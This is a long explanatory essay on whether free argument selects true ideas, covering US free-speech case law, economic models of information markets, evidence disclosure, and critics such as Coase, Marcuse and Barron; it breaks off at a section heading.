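Even then, people's acceptance of an idea may be weak evidence that it is true. Suppose people accept 60% of the true ideas they hear argued and 40% of the false ones. If half of all ideas are true, an accepted idea has a 60% chance of being true. But if only 10 of every 100 new ideas are true, people will accept 6 true ones and 36 false ones, so only about 14% of the ideas they accept will be true. Holmes could still call this the best test if officials would be even worse at picking out true ideas.

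On the other reading, calling a political idea true means only that the community has accepted it or will, so the test has no independent truth to detect. If Americans argued freely for ten years and then chose a dictatorship, nobody could say they had made a mistake, at least until they changed their minds. The claim that truth wins in open argument then becomes true by definition, as Ho and Schauer warned.

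Holmes's essay *Natural Law*, published the year before *Abrams*, supports both readings. In Teaching American History's text of the essay, he recalls saying when he was young that truth was the majority vote of the nation "that could lick all others". He still thinks this was correct insofar as our test of truth refers to a present majority or an imagined future one. Yet he also writes that we have been "cocksure of many things that were not so", which makes sense only if there are facts to be wrong about. If he alone saw a table in the room, he would conclude that "probably something is wrong with my works". Here he treats other people's agreement as evidence of whether the table is there, which does not depend on their vote.

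But he thinks argument cannot change basic preferences. You cannot argue a man into liking a glass of beer, he writes, and when such differences go far enough "we try to kill the other man". Free discussion cannot test which side is right if neither side's preference is a matter of fact.

His dissent in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) leans further towards the second reading. The Court voted 7–2 to uphold Benjamin Gitlow's conviction for publishing communist material, under a state law against advocating the violent overthrow of government (Free Speech Center, *Gitlow v. New York*). Holmes wrote that if belief in proletarian dictatorship is destined to win over "the dominant forces of the community", free speech means letting it have its way (Holmes 1925, *Dissenting Opinion in Gitlow v. New York*). He did not ask whether the belief was true. He also wrote that "eloquence may set fire to reason",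 so he did not assume that people accept only what good arguments support. Blocher (2025), in *Gitlow as a Guide to Holmes*, thinks that fire was a much more fundamental metaphor for Holmes than the market.

Blasi's reading avoids the choice. Holmes calls truth the only ground on which people's wishes "safely can be carried out", and Blasi takes the danger to be that people in power may enforce their own version of the truth. On this reading, the market's merit is that it is the most workable alternative to official decree. This is a form of the comparative claim, and it implies nothing about who wins an argument. Stanley Fish instead interprets Holmes as caring more about the process of competition than its results, but Blasi reasonably objects that Holmes usually judged laws by their consequences.

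The essay suggests that Holmes may have held both views, one about tables and triangles and the other about ultimate political aims. That would explain why the *Gitlow* dissent, which is about who should govern, does not appeal to truth. But in *Abrams* he neither drew this distinction nor gave a reason why competition should favour true ideas. A lawyer who cites him to show that truth wins is citing either a definition or an unsupported assertion.

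### "If there be time"

Louis Brandeis joined both of these dissents, though he later admitted, as quoted by the American Historical Association, that in 1919 he had thought "at the subject, not through it". He set out his own view in a separate opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927). Anita Whitney had helped to found a communist party in California, where, according to the National Constitution Center, the law made it a crime to belong to an organisation that called for crime or violence to bring about political change. The Court upheld her conviction, and Brandeis agreed with the result because she had not raised the right objection at her trial.

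In *Whitney v. California* (Milestone Documents), Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence", and only an emergency can justify repression. He expected this remedy to work, at least among "courageous, self-reliant men" who trust in reasoning. According to the legal scholar Ash Bhagwat, cited in Dorf on Law (2013), Holmes saw free speech as a struggle for survival, while Brandeis thought of people deliberating about a common good. Brandeis is therefore closer than Holmes to the claim that truth wins in open argument.

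We can check his condition before the argument starts. Suppose a false rumour spreads at nine in the morning that a bank has run out of money. Depositors empty it by noon, and the next day auditors publish figures showing that it was sound. Everyone who reads the figures may believe them, but the bank has already failed. A false rumour that the bank plans to close next year would leave months to answer it.

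More time helps, however, only if the correction reaches more of the people who believe the falsehood. If 1,000 people believe a false accusation, 400 of them see the correction and 300 of those accept it, then 700 still believe the accusation.

### From "the market" to "the marketplace of ideas"

The full phrase entered the Supreme Court's opinions in *United States v. Rumely* (1953). Edward Rumely ran an organisation that sold political books, and he refused to tell a congressional committee on lobbying who had bought them in bulk. The Court ruled that the committee had no authority to demand the names. Justice William O. Douglas, agreeing with the result, wrote that such a publisher, like a newspaper, "bids for the minds of men in the market place of ideas".

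Douglas was describing a publisher who competes for readers and should not have to identify them to the government. He did not say that the best book would win. The Court added that claim in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), a case about whether broadcasters had to offer airtime for replies. It wrote that the First Amendment preserves a marketplace of ideas "in which truth will ultimately prevail". This long-run claim is stronger than anything in Holmes's dissent.

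The image also spread to other kinds of speech. In 1976 the Court relied on the importance of the free flow of information to protect pharmacists' right to advertise drug prices. According to Dorf on Law, Healy's book *The Great Dissent* attributes today's strong protection of commercial speech and the *Citizens United* ruling on corporate political spending largely to Holmes's market metaphor.

### Why the Court protected a lie about a medal

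In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a Californian water board, falsely told a public meeting that he was a retired marine and had won the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about having received military decorations. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the Court had held that falsity alone does not put a statement outside the First Amendment.

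Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, quoted Holmes's "best test" and argued that the remedy for false speech is true speech. Lawyers call this the *counter-speech doctrine*. Kennedy had evidence that the remedy had worked on Alvarez. People ridiculed him online, the press reported the lie, and a fellow board member called for his resignation. Kennedy added that the government could publish an online database of medal winners. He also feared what officials might do with a general power to punish falsehood. Two other justices agreed that the law went too far but applied a less demanding standard.

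In effect, Kennedy made the government prove that counter-speech would fail, without himself showing that it usually succeeds. A false claim to the Medal of Honor is unusually easy to answer, because anyone can look up its few thousand recipients. If Alvarez had falsely claimed that a dying officer had praised his courage in private, nobody could have looked it up. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Defense Department could not compile a complete list even for medals.

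### Where the law does not wait for an answer

The lawyers defending the Stolen Valor Act pointed out that the law already punishes some lies, such as fraud and defamation. According to the US Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), they asked the Court to infer a broader rule covering any false statement, and the Court refused. That leaves open why the law should treat defamation differently from a lie about one's own medals.

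In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court said that the competition of other ideas should correct even pernicious opinions, but also that defamation law rests on the experience that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie". The judges therefore trusted open argument to deal with a bad political theory, but not to repair the reputation of a man falsely called a criminal.

How much courts trusted free discussion to correct a falsehood depended partly on whether the person it harmed could reply. Politicians and celebrities can usually get their denials into the news, so to win a defamation suit they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Private people are less likely to be heard, and most states let them win damages by proving only carelessness.

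In a fraud, there may be no argument. Someone selling a fake cure speaks to one customer at a time, with nobody to contradict him, and the customer pays before learning that the cure is fake. Even so, courts set strict requirements for proving fraud. In 2003, when the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for misleading donors, it stressed that these requirements leave "breathing room" for honest speech. After *Alvarez*, Congress used the exception for fraud to pass a new Stolen Valor Act in 2013, which punishes people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

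A lawsuit for fraud or libel still settles the question by argument, but the jury has to listen to both sides and can hear the liar cross-examined. The law provides for argument under rules in these cases on the assumption that argument outside the courtroom will come too late or never happen.

### Deepfakes and a counsellor's office

Several American states have tried to add an exception for fake videos and recordings of politicians. Hawaii prohibited people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes. A federal judge struck down the law in January 2026. She objected to its restrictions on protected political speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional,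 Court Says* (2026).

Another court had already rejected a similar Californian law. According to AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, that court concluded that AI does not justify departing from established free speech principles. The parties had disputed whether counter-speech works against political deepfakes. California's expert suggested that these deepfakes may be "sticky", and Ayers, in *Ayers Declaration, Kohls v. Bonta*, examined whether the evidence supported him. Even if counter-speech works, a fake that appears the night before an election raises Brandeis's problem, because voters may not see the correction until they have voted.

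US Supreme Court justices disagreed over the marketplace metaphor in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026. Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. The Court held by eight votes to one that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint because it let her support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. It sent the case back for stricter review. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the First Amendment reflects both an individual right to speak and "faith in the free marketplace of ideas" as a way to find truth.

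Gorsuch's main example applies Mill's point about fallibility to a profession. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and he argued that, on Colorado's reasoning, a state at that time could have forbidden counsellors to tell gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, replied that a patient's treatment is not part of the marketplace of ideas. She quoted the legal scholar Robert Post, who wrote that in medical practice "we insist upon competence, not debate". She argued that doctors compete for acceptance through papers, speeches and experiments, which can change the standard of care, but that patients come to a professional because they lack the knowledge to judge for themselves. She pointed to the medical profession's broad consensus that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful, and noted that a state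 may stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less.

Jackson describes the counsellor's office more accurately. A child there hears one expert in private, and nobody challenges what the expert says. But Gorsuch's argument can hold even if the child judges poorly, because it requires only that the official standard may be wrong and that the ban would make the error harder to discover. The ban would do little to prevent correction if professions correct themselves mainly through published research, which Colorado left free. It would hinder correction more if counsellors find mistakes mainly by trying different approaches with their clients.

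## Does competition among ideas select the true ones?

Judges who trust the marketplace of ideas are comparing speech to a market. Economists can say fairly precisely what competition among sellers, such as bakers, achieves and under what conditions. If ideas compete in the same way, economic theory should help us work out whether the winning ideas will be true.

### What buyers get from competition

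Goldman and Cox take the market comparison literally in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, and conclude that it rests partly on a confusion about what competitive markets maximise. In a perfectly competitive market, buyers get the goods they are willing to pay for, at a price that just covers the cost of making them. Economists call this result efficient, meaning that nobody could become better off, by their own standards, without somebody else becoming worse off. If 70 customers in 100 prefer white bread to a healthier brown loaf, bakers will make mostly white bread, and the result is still efficient.

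Newspapers could compete in the same way. Suppose a town's schools are poor, and 70 of its 100 newspaper readers prefer a paper that praises the schools, while 30 want accurate reports. Publishers will supply both papers, and 70 readers will wrongly believe the schools are good. As long as their belief affects nobody else, this is efficient too, because the 70 would consider themselves worse off with the accurate paper.

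People often want the truth even when it is inconvenient, as a traveller does when asking when a train leaves, but wanting the truth helps only if they can recognise it. Goldman and Cox point out that people who buy information don't know beforehand what it will be, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it is true. Schauer mentions people who buy soap that supposedly washes off fat, or earrings that supposedly make the wearer thin. These buyers presumably want to lose weight, not to believe something false, yet the evidence against the products seems to have little effect on sales.

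In a 1970 paper on used cars, which Goldman and Cox cite, the economist George Akerlof showed how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good products off the market. Suppose an accurate news report costs $10 to produce and an invented one costs $1. Readers would pay $14 for an accurate report and nothing for an invented one, but they cannot tell which is which. If half of all reports are accurate, readers will pay at most $7, so an honest publisher loses at least $3 on each report while a dishonest one makes up to $6. As honest publishers give up, readers trust the news less and pay less for it, which drives out more honest publishers even though every reader prefers accurate reports.

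### Costs that fall on other people

Many false beliefs mostly hurt people other than the believer, who therefore has less reason to check them than a shoe buyer has to check the size. Suppose a town of 10,000 people votes on a flood wall, and the wrong decision will cost each resident $1,000. One voter could spend an evening reading the engineers' report, which would change her vote from wrong to right. If her vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, reading the report is worth $10,000 to the town but only $1 to her, so she could reasonably decide not to read it.

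A publisher who sells to voters like her has little reason to print the engineers' findings. More competition doesn't solve this, because rival publishers will also try to give her what she wants.

False claims can also take much less time to make than to refute. Someone can write in one minute that a restaurant poisoned six customers, while a reporter might need two hours of phone calls to find out whether it did. In a 40-hour week, one person could make 2,400 such claims and one reporter could check 20 of them.

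Asserting something takes less time than checking it. A true accusation takes no longer to write than a false one, and a restaurant that did poison its customers can deny it as quickly as an innocent one. This hurts truth because an honest speaker has to check a claim before making it, while someone who doesn't care whether it is true can skip that step.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) note in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* that a newspaper cannot copyright facts, so it earns nothing from people who read its discoveries elsewhere. This puts honest reporters in a harder position, but other papers can also copy a refutation for free, and readers may stop believing a source after its first few false stories. How much a refutation helps depends on whether it reaches the people who need it. Goldman and Cox cite a 1995 study of physics journals in which published corrections did not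 appear very effective at stopping a mistake from spreading. If corrections have trouble reaching physicists, who have strong reasons to want the right answer, they will probably do worse with the general public.

### Coase's challenge

When a market for goods fails in these ways, economists usually consider regulation. In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), the economist Ronald Coase asked why so few people want to regulate ideas for the same reasons. He observed that people usually assume officials are competent and well-meaning when they regulate food, but incompetent and badly motivated when they regulate books. They also assume that consumers need help choosing between products but can choose well between economic policies without any.

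Coase saw no fundamental difference between the market for goods and the market for ideas. He argued that if we judge them by the same standards, the case for government intervention is "much stronger" for ideas. People who spread harmful ideas do not compensate those they harm, and the public is probably no better at judging economic policies than at judging food. Newspapers and politicians make many misleading statements, yet people who approve of a Federal Trade Commission to police advertising would reject a Federal Press Commission without considering it.

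Coase explained the difference in attitudes by the self-interest and self-esteem of intellectuals, who work in the market for ideas and would rather regulate others than be regulated themselves. For example, British newspapers accepted a government-controlled broadcasting monopoly. He thought they did so mainly because commercial stations would have competed with them for advertising. The monopoly's original terms barred the BBC from broadcasting news before seven in the evening. Coase also suspected that the public is more interested in the struggle between truth and falsehood than in the truth itself. If so, writers benefit when a controversy continues and have less reason to settle it.

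Coase himself raises the objection that these motives don't make the case for free speech wrong. He doesn't argue that officials would be good at picking out true ideas, only that our view of government should be consistent. Officials should regulate goods less if they are as incompetent as defenders of free speech think, or regulate ideas more if they are as capable as supporters of consumer protection think. He also considers a middle position, with less regulation of goods and perhaps more of ideas.

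But Mill's argument against lasting bans on opinions suggests that regulating ideas, unlike regulating goods, can prevent people from exposing the regulator's mistakes. Chemists can publish evidence that an official was wrong to ban a safe food, unless he bans their article too. This is a reason to require stronger grounds for regulating ideas than goods, even if both markets fail equally often. Coase allows that different markets may need different rules, but he declines to discuss the role of free discussion in a democracy, where this difference matters most.

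### Other reasons people accept ideas

Competition selects true ideas only if their truth helps explain why people accept them. Schauer doubts that it explains much, because many other things affect belief. People are more likely to accept a claim if the speaker has charisma or authority, if they hear it often or see it with pictures, if it fits what they already believe or think others believe, and if it makes them feel good. His example is phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals character, which succeeded with both scientists and the public in the nineteenth century.

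This list is consistent with truth having an advantage. Suppose being true doubles a claim's odds of beating its rival, so that it wins two times in three if nothing else matters. Now suppose one side also has a more charming speaker, who multiplies that side's odds by four, and each side has the charming speaker half the time. The true claim wins about 89% of the contests in which it has the charming speaker and 33% of the others, or 61% overall. If charm multiplies the odds by 20 instead, the true claim wins only 53% overall. Influences that favour each side half the time reduce truth's advantage but don't reverse it.

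But the advantage can disappear if these influences favour falsehood more often than truth. This seems likely on some subjects, because a liar can choose whichever story will please the audience, while an honest speaker has to report what happened. A quack, for example, can promise every patient a quick and painless cure even when none exists.

Ingber (1984) similarly argues in *The Marketplace of Ideas* that the market model requires people to separate an idea's substance from how it is presented, which psychological research suggests they often fail to do. When the evidence is uncertain, a speaker who admits this may lose to a demagogue who claims to know the answer, which puts truth at a disadvantage.

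Ingber mainly objects that the market favours established ideas. Schools and the mass media teach people what to take seriously, and he thinks courts protect dissenters mainly when they have respectable support. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Feiner, a street speaker who kept talking when police told him to stop after a spectator threatened violence. In the 1960s it protected civil rights demonstrators, although Ingber thinks their marches were as likely as Feiner's speech to provoke hostile crowds.

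A bias towards established ideas is not always a bias against truth. People who reject every new opinion, like Milton's licenser, will usually be right if most new opinions are wrong. Ingber also weakens his case by rejecting objective truth and describing truth as "preconditioned choice". If that were so, he could still complain that the market treats outsiders unfairly, but not that it makes people believe falsehoods.

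### Two opponents and a land valuation

Economists have also found conditions under which competition leads to the truth even if every speaker is selfish. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied interested parties who try to influence a decision with verifiable evidence, which a speaker can show or withhold but cannot forge.

Suppose a city takes a farmer's field to build a road, and a judge must decide what the field was worth, between 0 and 10 million dollars. The farmer wants a high figure and the city wants a low one. Both know the true value is 7 million dollars and have documents that prove it.

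If the judge leans towards 5, the farmer will lose 2 million by staying silent, so she shows the documents. If he leans towards 9, the city shows them. Selective evidence doesn't help either side for long. If the farmer shows only that a better field nearby sold for 9, and this moves the judge to 9, the city again has a reason to produce the full documents. The judge ends up at 7, the only figure at which neither side can gain by showing more.

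This works even if both parties are dishonest and the judge starts out knowing nothing about land, as long as he understands the documents and bases his decision on them.

Less obviously, a clever judge could do as well with only one party. Suppose only the farmer appears, and the judge knows she has the documents. He can announce that he will assume the field is worthless unless she proves otherwise. She will then prove that it is worth 7 million, and if it were worth only 1 million, she would prove that instead. Even a party with bad news discloses it, because hiding it would look worse than admitting it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

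A more trusting judge might assume that the field is worth 5 million until he sees evidence. The farmer would then produce the documents if the true value were above 5 million, but keep quiet if it were 3 million. Hearing from ten of her neighbours would not help the judge if they all wanted high land prices, because he needs someone who wants a low figure. This illustrates Milgrom and Roberts's finding that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough when he isn't. Opposed interests among the parties can make up for his lack of sophistication or information. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known.

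### Removing one assumption at a time

**The parties can forge evidence.** Suppose the city forges a survey that values the field at 3 million, and the judge cannot tell it from the farmer's genuine survey, which values it at 7 million. If he splits the difference, he arrives at 5 million. The farmer may then forge a survey of her own that values it at 10 million, and the city may lower its figure to 0. Once both sides forge whatever suits them, the judge can learn nothing about the field from the documents.

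How far this goes depends on how hard it is to falsify evidence. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can still rely on opposed parties if misreporting would take a prohibitive amount of resources. The difficult cases are those in which the parties can spare the resources, like a manager who takes staff off productive work to fabricate data. For such cases, *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) recommends hearing people with opposed interests in public, one after the other. It proves that this procedure always has an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody has a reason to depart from, in which everyone does as well as if they all knew the facts. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that real people will settle into that equilibrium.

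**One side lacks the evidence.** Suppose the field is worth 3 million, but only the farmer has the documents that prove it. The city wants to show them to the judge but can't, and the farmer has no reason to. A trusting judge keeps his estimate at 5 million. A sceptical judge could take her silence as a sign that the value is low, but this is reliable only if he knows she has the documents.

Suppose the judge knows that the field is worth either 3 or 7 million, with equal probability, and that the farmer has documents only half the time. She stays silent whenever the value is 3 million, and also when it is 7 million but she has no documents. When she is silent, the field is worth 3 million two times in three, so the judge's best estimate is about 4.3 million, which is too high if the field is worth 3 million and much too low if it is worth 7 million. So even a perfectly rational judge can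 go wrong when nobody can be sure who has what evidence.

**The parties share an interest.** Suppose the official who represents the city is the farmer's brother and wants her to get as much as possible. If the field is worth 3 million and the judge leans towards 8 million, neither party will correct him. Goldman and Cox note that Milgrom and Roberts exclude this case by assuming that any decision other than the fully informed one leaves at least one party worse off.

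Political opponents can share an interest in withholding a fact even if neither is corrupt. Two candidates may both know that the government cannot pay for pensions without raising taxes, and each may expect to lose votes by proving it. Voters can then listen to every speech on both sides without learning the most important fact.

**The proof is too long to follow.** Suppose the field's value depends on the minerals under it, and the proof is a 4,000-page geological survey. The farmer hands over all of it, but the judge knows no geology and has time to read only 100 pages. The city claims the survey contains a serious error, and the farmer denies it. The judge has to decide whom to trust, just as he would if neither had shown him any evidence. He can narrow the problem by making the city name the page with the error, but this helps only if he can understand that page. The same difficulty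 arises in AI debate.

Goldman and Cox say that unravelling occurs only when people can verify disclosed information and punish lying, and they doubt how far these conditions hold outside special cases. A valuation hearing may meet them fairly well, since witnesses who lie commit perjury, but a public argument about immigration usually doesn't.

### Does competition make news more accurate?

The judge in the example also hears both sides, while someone who buys a newspaper may read no other. Gentzkow and Shapiro reviewed what economic theory and the history of journalism suggest about competition in news. They found that its effect on accuracy depends largely on whether the inaccuracy starts with the suppliers of news or with its readers.

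Competition works best when a government or a publisher wants to hide something that readers want to know. Gentzkow and Shapiro simplify a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, in which several newspapers have the same damaging story and the government tries to bribe them not to print it. A newspaper that printed the story alone would get all the readers, so the government must pay each one at least what it would earn by doing that. If that is $2 million, and the government would pay up to $9 million in total to hide the story, it can silence four newspapers but not five.

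The publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, followed much the same pattern. In 1971 the Nixon administration obtained a court order that stopped the *New York Times* from printing the papers. Their source, Daniel Ellsberg, offered them to three television networks, which refused, and then to the *Washington Post*, which saw a chance to raise its standing and published them. In 2004, at the military's request, CBS delayed showing photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. It broadcast them after learning that *The New Yorker* was about to publish some.

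These cases show that competition can bring facts out, but people still have to believe them. A nineteenth-century scandal gives some evidence that they can. When the *New York Sun* reported that the Crédit Mobilier company had bribed mainly Republican congressmen, Republican papers called the story a lie, and their readers were at first much less likely to learn the main facts. Later, the Republican papers reported as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that Republican editors feared losing credibility once some of their readers learned the facts from other papers. If that is right, competition helped even people who read only one side's papers.

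Competition is less reliable when readers themselves prefer slanted news. A reader may believe that the paper he agrees with is the most accurate, and this need not be irrational. Someone who knows that Elvis Presley is dead has good reason to distrust a paper that reports he is alive, and a person with a false belief will distrust an accurate paper for the same reason. A competitor can still win this reader away from the slanted paper by clearly exposing its errors. When bloggers showed that CBS had relied on a forged memo about President George W. Bush's military service, other networks spread the news and CBS eventually apologised to its viewers.

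But a reader who enjoys hearing bad things about the other party will not mind learning that his paper leaves out the rest. More competition may give him a wider choice of papers that never contradict him. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare this to a trial in which half the jury hears only the prosecution and the other half only the defence.

They conclude that competition is good at limiting distortions that suppliers introduce, but can either reduce or increase distortions that readers want. They admit that the second conclusion is uncertain. Their evidence that competition prevents outright distortion meant to please readers is mostly anecdotal, and a few famous exposures don't show how many false stories went unexposed.

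### Is a censor any better?

A defender of free speech can accept most of these criticisms. FIRE's essay concedes that some false ideas, such as the flat earth, survive overwhelming evidence, and argues that free speech is valuable mainly because it lets us find out what people really think. A defender can also reply that even a bad market in ideas may be better than a censor who makes mistakes. Several critics of the market accept part of this comparative claim. Goldman and Cox say that the state is suspect because it often has an interest in the outcome and may be incompetent, though they don't conclude that regulation never helps. Ingber calls the proposed reforms unworkable and dangerous.

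Some evidence supports the claim. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study of many countries in which state control of the media was associated with less democratic government and worse health. This is only a correlation, and bad governments may both seize newspapers and neglect hospitals. A Swedish study is more helpful because it looked at a change within one country, where political knowledge and participation rose after private television ended a public monopoly. But the political scientist John Zaller found that British public television news was more informative than American commercial news, and that American local news was worst in the most competitive markets. None of these studies directly compares free discussion with censorship or measures how many of people's beliefs are true.

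The best argument for the comparative claim concerns which mistakes a censor makes. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a government has little interest in controlling most news and tends to intervene during wars and scandals, when accurate information matters most. Suppose a state broadcaster reports 90 stories in 100 correctly and private newspapers report only 80. If the ten stories the broadcaster gets wrong include the five that would have brought down the government, citizens may be better off with the newspapers despite their lower overall accuracy.

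This is a strong argument against letting officials decide which political claims people may hear, but it doesn't apply equally to every rule about speech. *The Worst Test of Truth* notes that fraud and securities law already rest on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth. Securities law makes companies publish their accounts and punishes them for falsifying the figures, but leaves investors to argue about what the shares are worth. Rules like these make evidence available and deter forgery, two of the conditions that the farmer's judge needed. They work best when the official only has to check something like a sales figure. An official who tried to punish false claims about whether a tax cut will pay for itself would first have to settle that question.

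## Can argument be open when speakers are unequal?

An argument is open only if every side may speak and answer. Governments have often broken this condition, as when they refused to tolerate Catholics, whom Milton also excluded from toleration, or kept enslaved people out of public debate. Since the 1960s, critics have argued that people can be excluded almost as completely even where the law lets everyone speak. The audience may have absorbed the opinions of the powerful, newspapers may refuse to print a speaker's views, abuse may leave people unable to reply, or prejudice may stop listeners from believing them. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

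### Marcuse's case against tolerance

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, in *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), accepted Mill's view that free discussion serves the truth, but only among people who can think for themselves. He believed that few people in rich democracies could, because a few owners controlled the mass media, and the public had learned its opinions and the meanings of its words from those media. If people already think that preparing for war is a way of working for peace, a critic who proves that the government is preparing for war will not make them doubt that it wants peace.

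Marcuse concludes that even a balanced debate favours the established view. He imagines a magazine that prints a favourable and an unfavourable report on the FBI side by side, and expects the favourable one to win because readers already think so well of the FBI. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the FBI obeys the law, or odds of 9 to 1. Two opposing reports of equal weight leave her at 90%. If the reports together weigh 3 to 1 against the FBI, her odds fall to 3 to 1, and she is still 75% sure.

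However, a reader with excellent evidence for trusting the FBI should react the same way. The example supports Marcuse only if propaganda produced her confidence, and his evidence that it did is mostly remarks about commercials and newspaper layout. Public opinion was also less fixed than he thought. In August 1965 about a quarter of Americans told Gallup pollsters that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, and by 1971 about 60% did. Casualties may have changed more minds than arguments did, but the media had not made people incapable of turning against their government's war.

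Marcuse wanted society to stop tolerating groups that promoted armament, chauvinism, or racial and religious discrimination, or that opposed the extension of public services and medical care. He would have exempted art, but thought that schools and universities might need strict new limits on what they taught. His most powerful example was Nazism. He wrote that if German democracy had silenced the future Nazi leaders when they began campaigning, humanity might have avoided Auschwitz and a world war. Several German states did ban Hitler from speaking in public in the 1920s, and the Nazis still came to power. That is a reason to be less confident than Marcuse was, although the bans lasted only a few years and longer ones might have worked.

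Marcuse says that everyone who has learned to think rationally and independently is qualified to decide what to suppress, though in a thoroughly indoctrinated society this would be a small number of people. But an indoctrinated majority would not elect them, and the politicians, generals and businessmen who could appoint censors are the people he blames. If most voters could recognise good censors, they could also see through the propaganda themselves, and there would be little need for censors. Marcuse admitted in a 1968 postscript that his policy presupposed the goal it was supposed to achieve.

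His best reply is that an elite already controls what the public hears, so rule by intellectuals might be no worse. But his censors would all make mistakes in the same direction, which is the fault Milton found in licensers. In the postscript he also makes a milder proposal, that the Left should have more than equal representation in the media to offset its disadvantages. An editor could do this without silencing anyone, and readers could still criticise the editor's choice.

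### The only newspaper in town

Someone can reject Marcuse's low opinion of the public and still worry about who owns the press. Even excellent judges cannot judge an argument that nobody prints. The law professor Jerome Barron made this case in *Access to the Press* (1967). He thought the marketplace of ideas might have been realistic in the age of pamphlets but had become a romantic fiction. He wanted courts to interpret the First Amendment as requiring a monopoly newspaper to carry new ideas and old grievances. Heins and Freedman explain in *Reclaiming the First Amendment* that he wanted the public to have a constitutional right of access to print as well as broadcasting.

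The Supreme Court soon accepted something similar for broadcasting. In 1964 the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB carried a programme in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the politician Barry Goldwater. According to the Court, Hargis claimed that Cook had lost a previous job. Under a policy called the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission told the station to let Cook reply on air for free.

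In *Red Lion* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal order requiring a radio station to give reply time to a writer attacked in one of its broadcasts. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away. The ten who get licences hold them on behalf of the rest, and the Court put the rights of listeners before those of broadcasters. It said that the First Amendment does not protect "unlimited private censorship" in a medium that is not open to all.

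Newspapers won the opposite result five years later. Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union, was running for the Florida legislature in 1972 when the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him. One called him "Czar Tornillo" and brought up an illegal strike he had led. A 1913 Florida law entitled a candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply of the same length and prominence, but the *Herald* refused to print his. Barron argued Tornillo's case.

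In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court set out Barron's argument at length, including a report that newspapers competed effectively in only 4% of large American cities. It then unanimously struck down the Florida law, which entitled candidates to a reply when a newspaper criticised them. The justices reasoned that printing a reply costs money and takes up space that the editor wanted for something else, and they feared that editors would avoid criticising candidates so as not to owe them one. Even without these effects, they held, the government may not take over an editor's choice of what to print.

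The Court offered little evidence that the law would make editors avoid controversy. The law had been in force for about 60 years and had led to only one other recorded case. The Court's last reason does not depend on how editors react, but it leaves Barron's complaint unanswered. In a town with three radio stations and one newspaper, a candidate could demand airtime to reply on any of the stations, but not space in the newspaper, where he might need it most. One defence of this distinction is that the government licenses radio stations but not newspapers. Readers with only one paper still miss the other side, however its monopoly arose.

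By 2021 conservatives were making the argument for access. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts, and Texas officials said they were correcting a bias against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as private messages. But the majority also said that a platform that selects and ranks posts by its own standards acts like a newspaper editor. It said the government can enforce competition law but cannot force such a platform to carry more of some views just to improve the balance.

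It is uncertain how much the ruling settles. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, argues that the ruling mainly protects platforms when they enforce their content rules. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Samuel Alito considered only the decision to send the cases back binding. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge in the Florida case decided that the First Amendment covered the feeds of six platforms because human standards influenced them, but still sent the case to trial.

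State laws to protect children rest on other grounds and have had mixed results in court. In July 2026 an appeals court blocked a Texas requirement that platforms filter harmful material for minors because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts (CNA, *US appeals court blocks part of Texas children's online safety law*). Another appeals court let Florida ban accounts for children under 14, partly because it thought the ban did not depend on what anyone said (CBS News, *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*). Neither decision gives adults a right to restore their posts after a platform removes them.

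The best reply to Barron today is that anyone can publish online for almost nothing, but a right to post would not give a speaker an audience. Facebook's users share more than 100 billion messages a day, and each person sees a tiny fraction of them. Guaranteeing one speaker an audience would therefore take attention away from someone else.

### Speech that stops a reply

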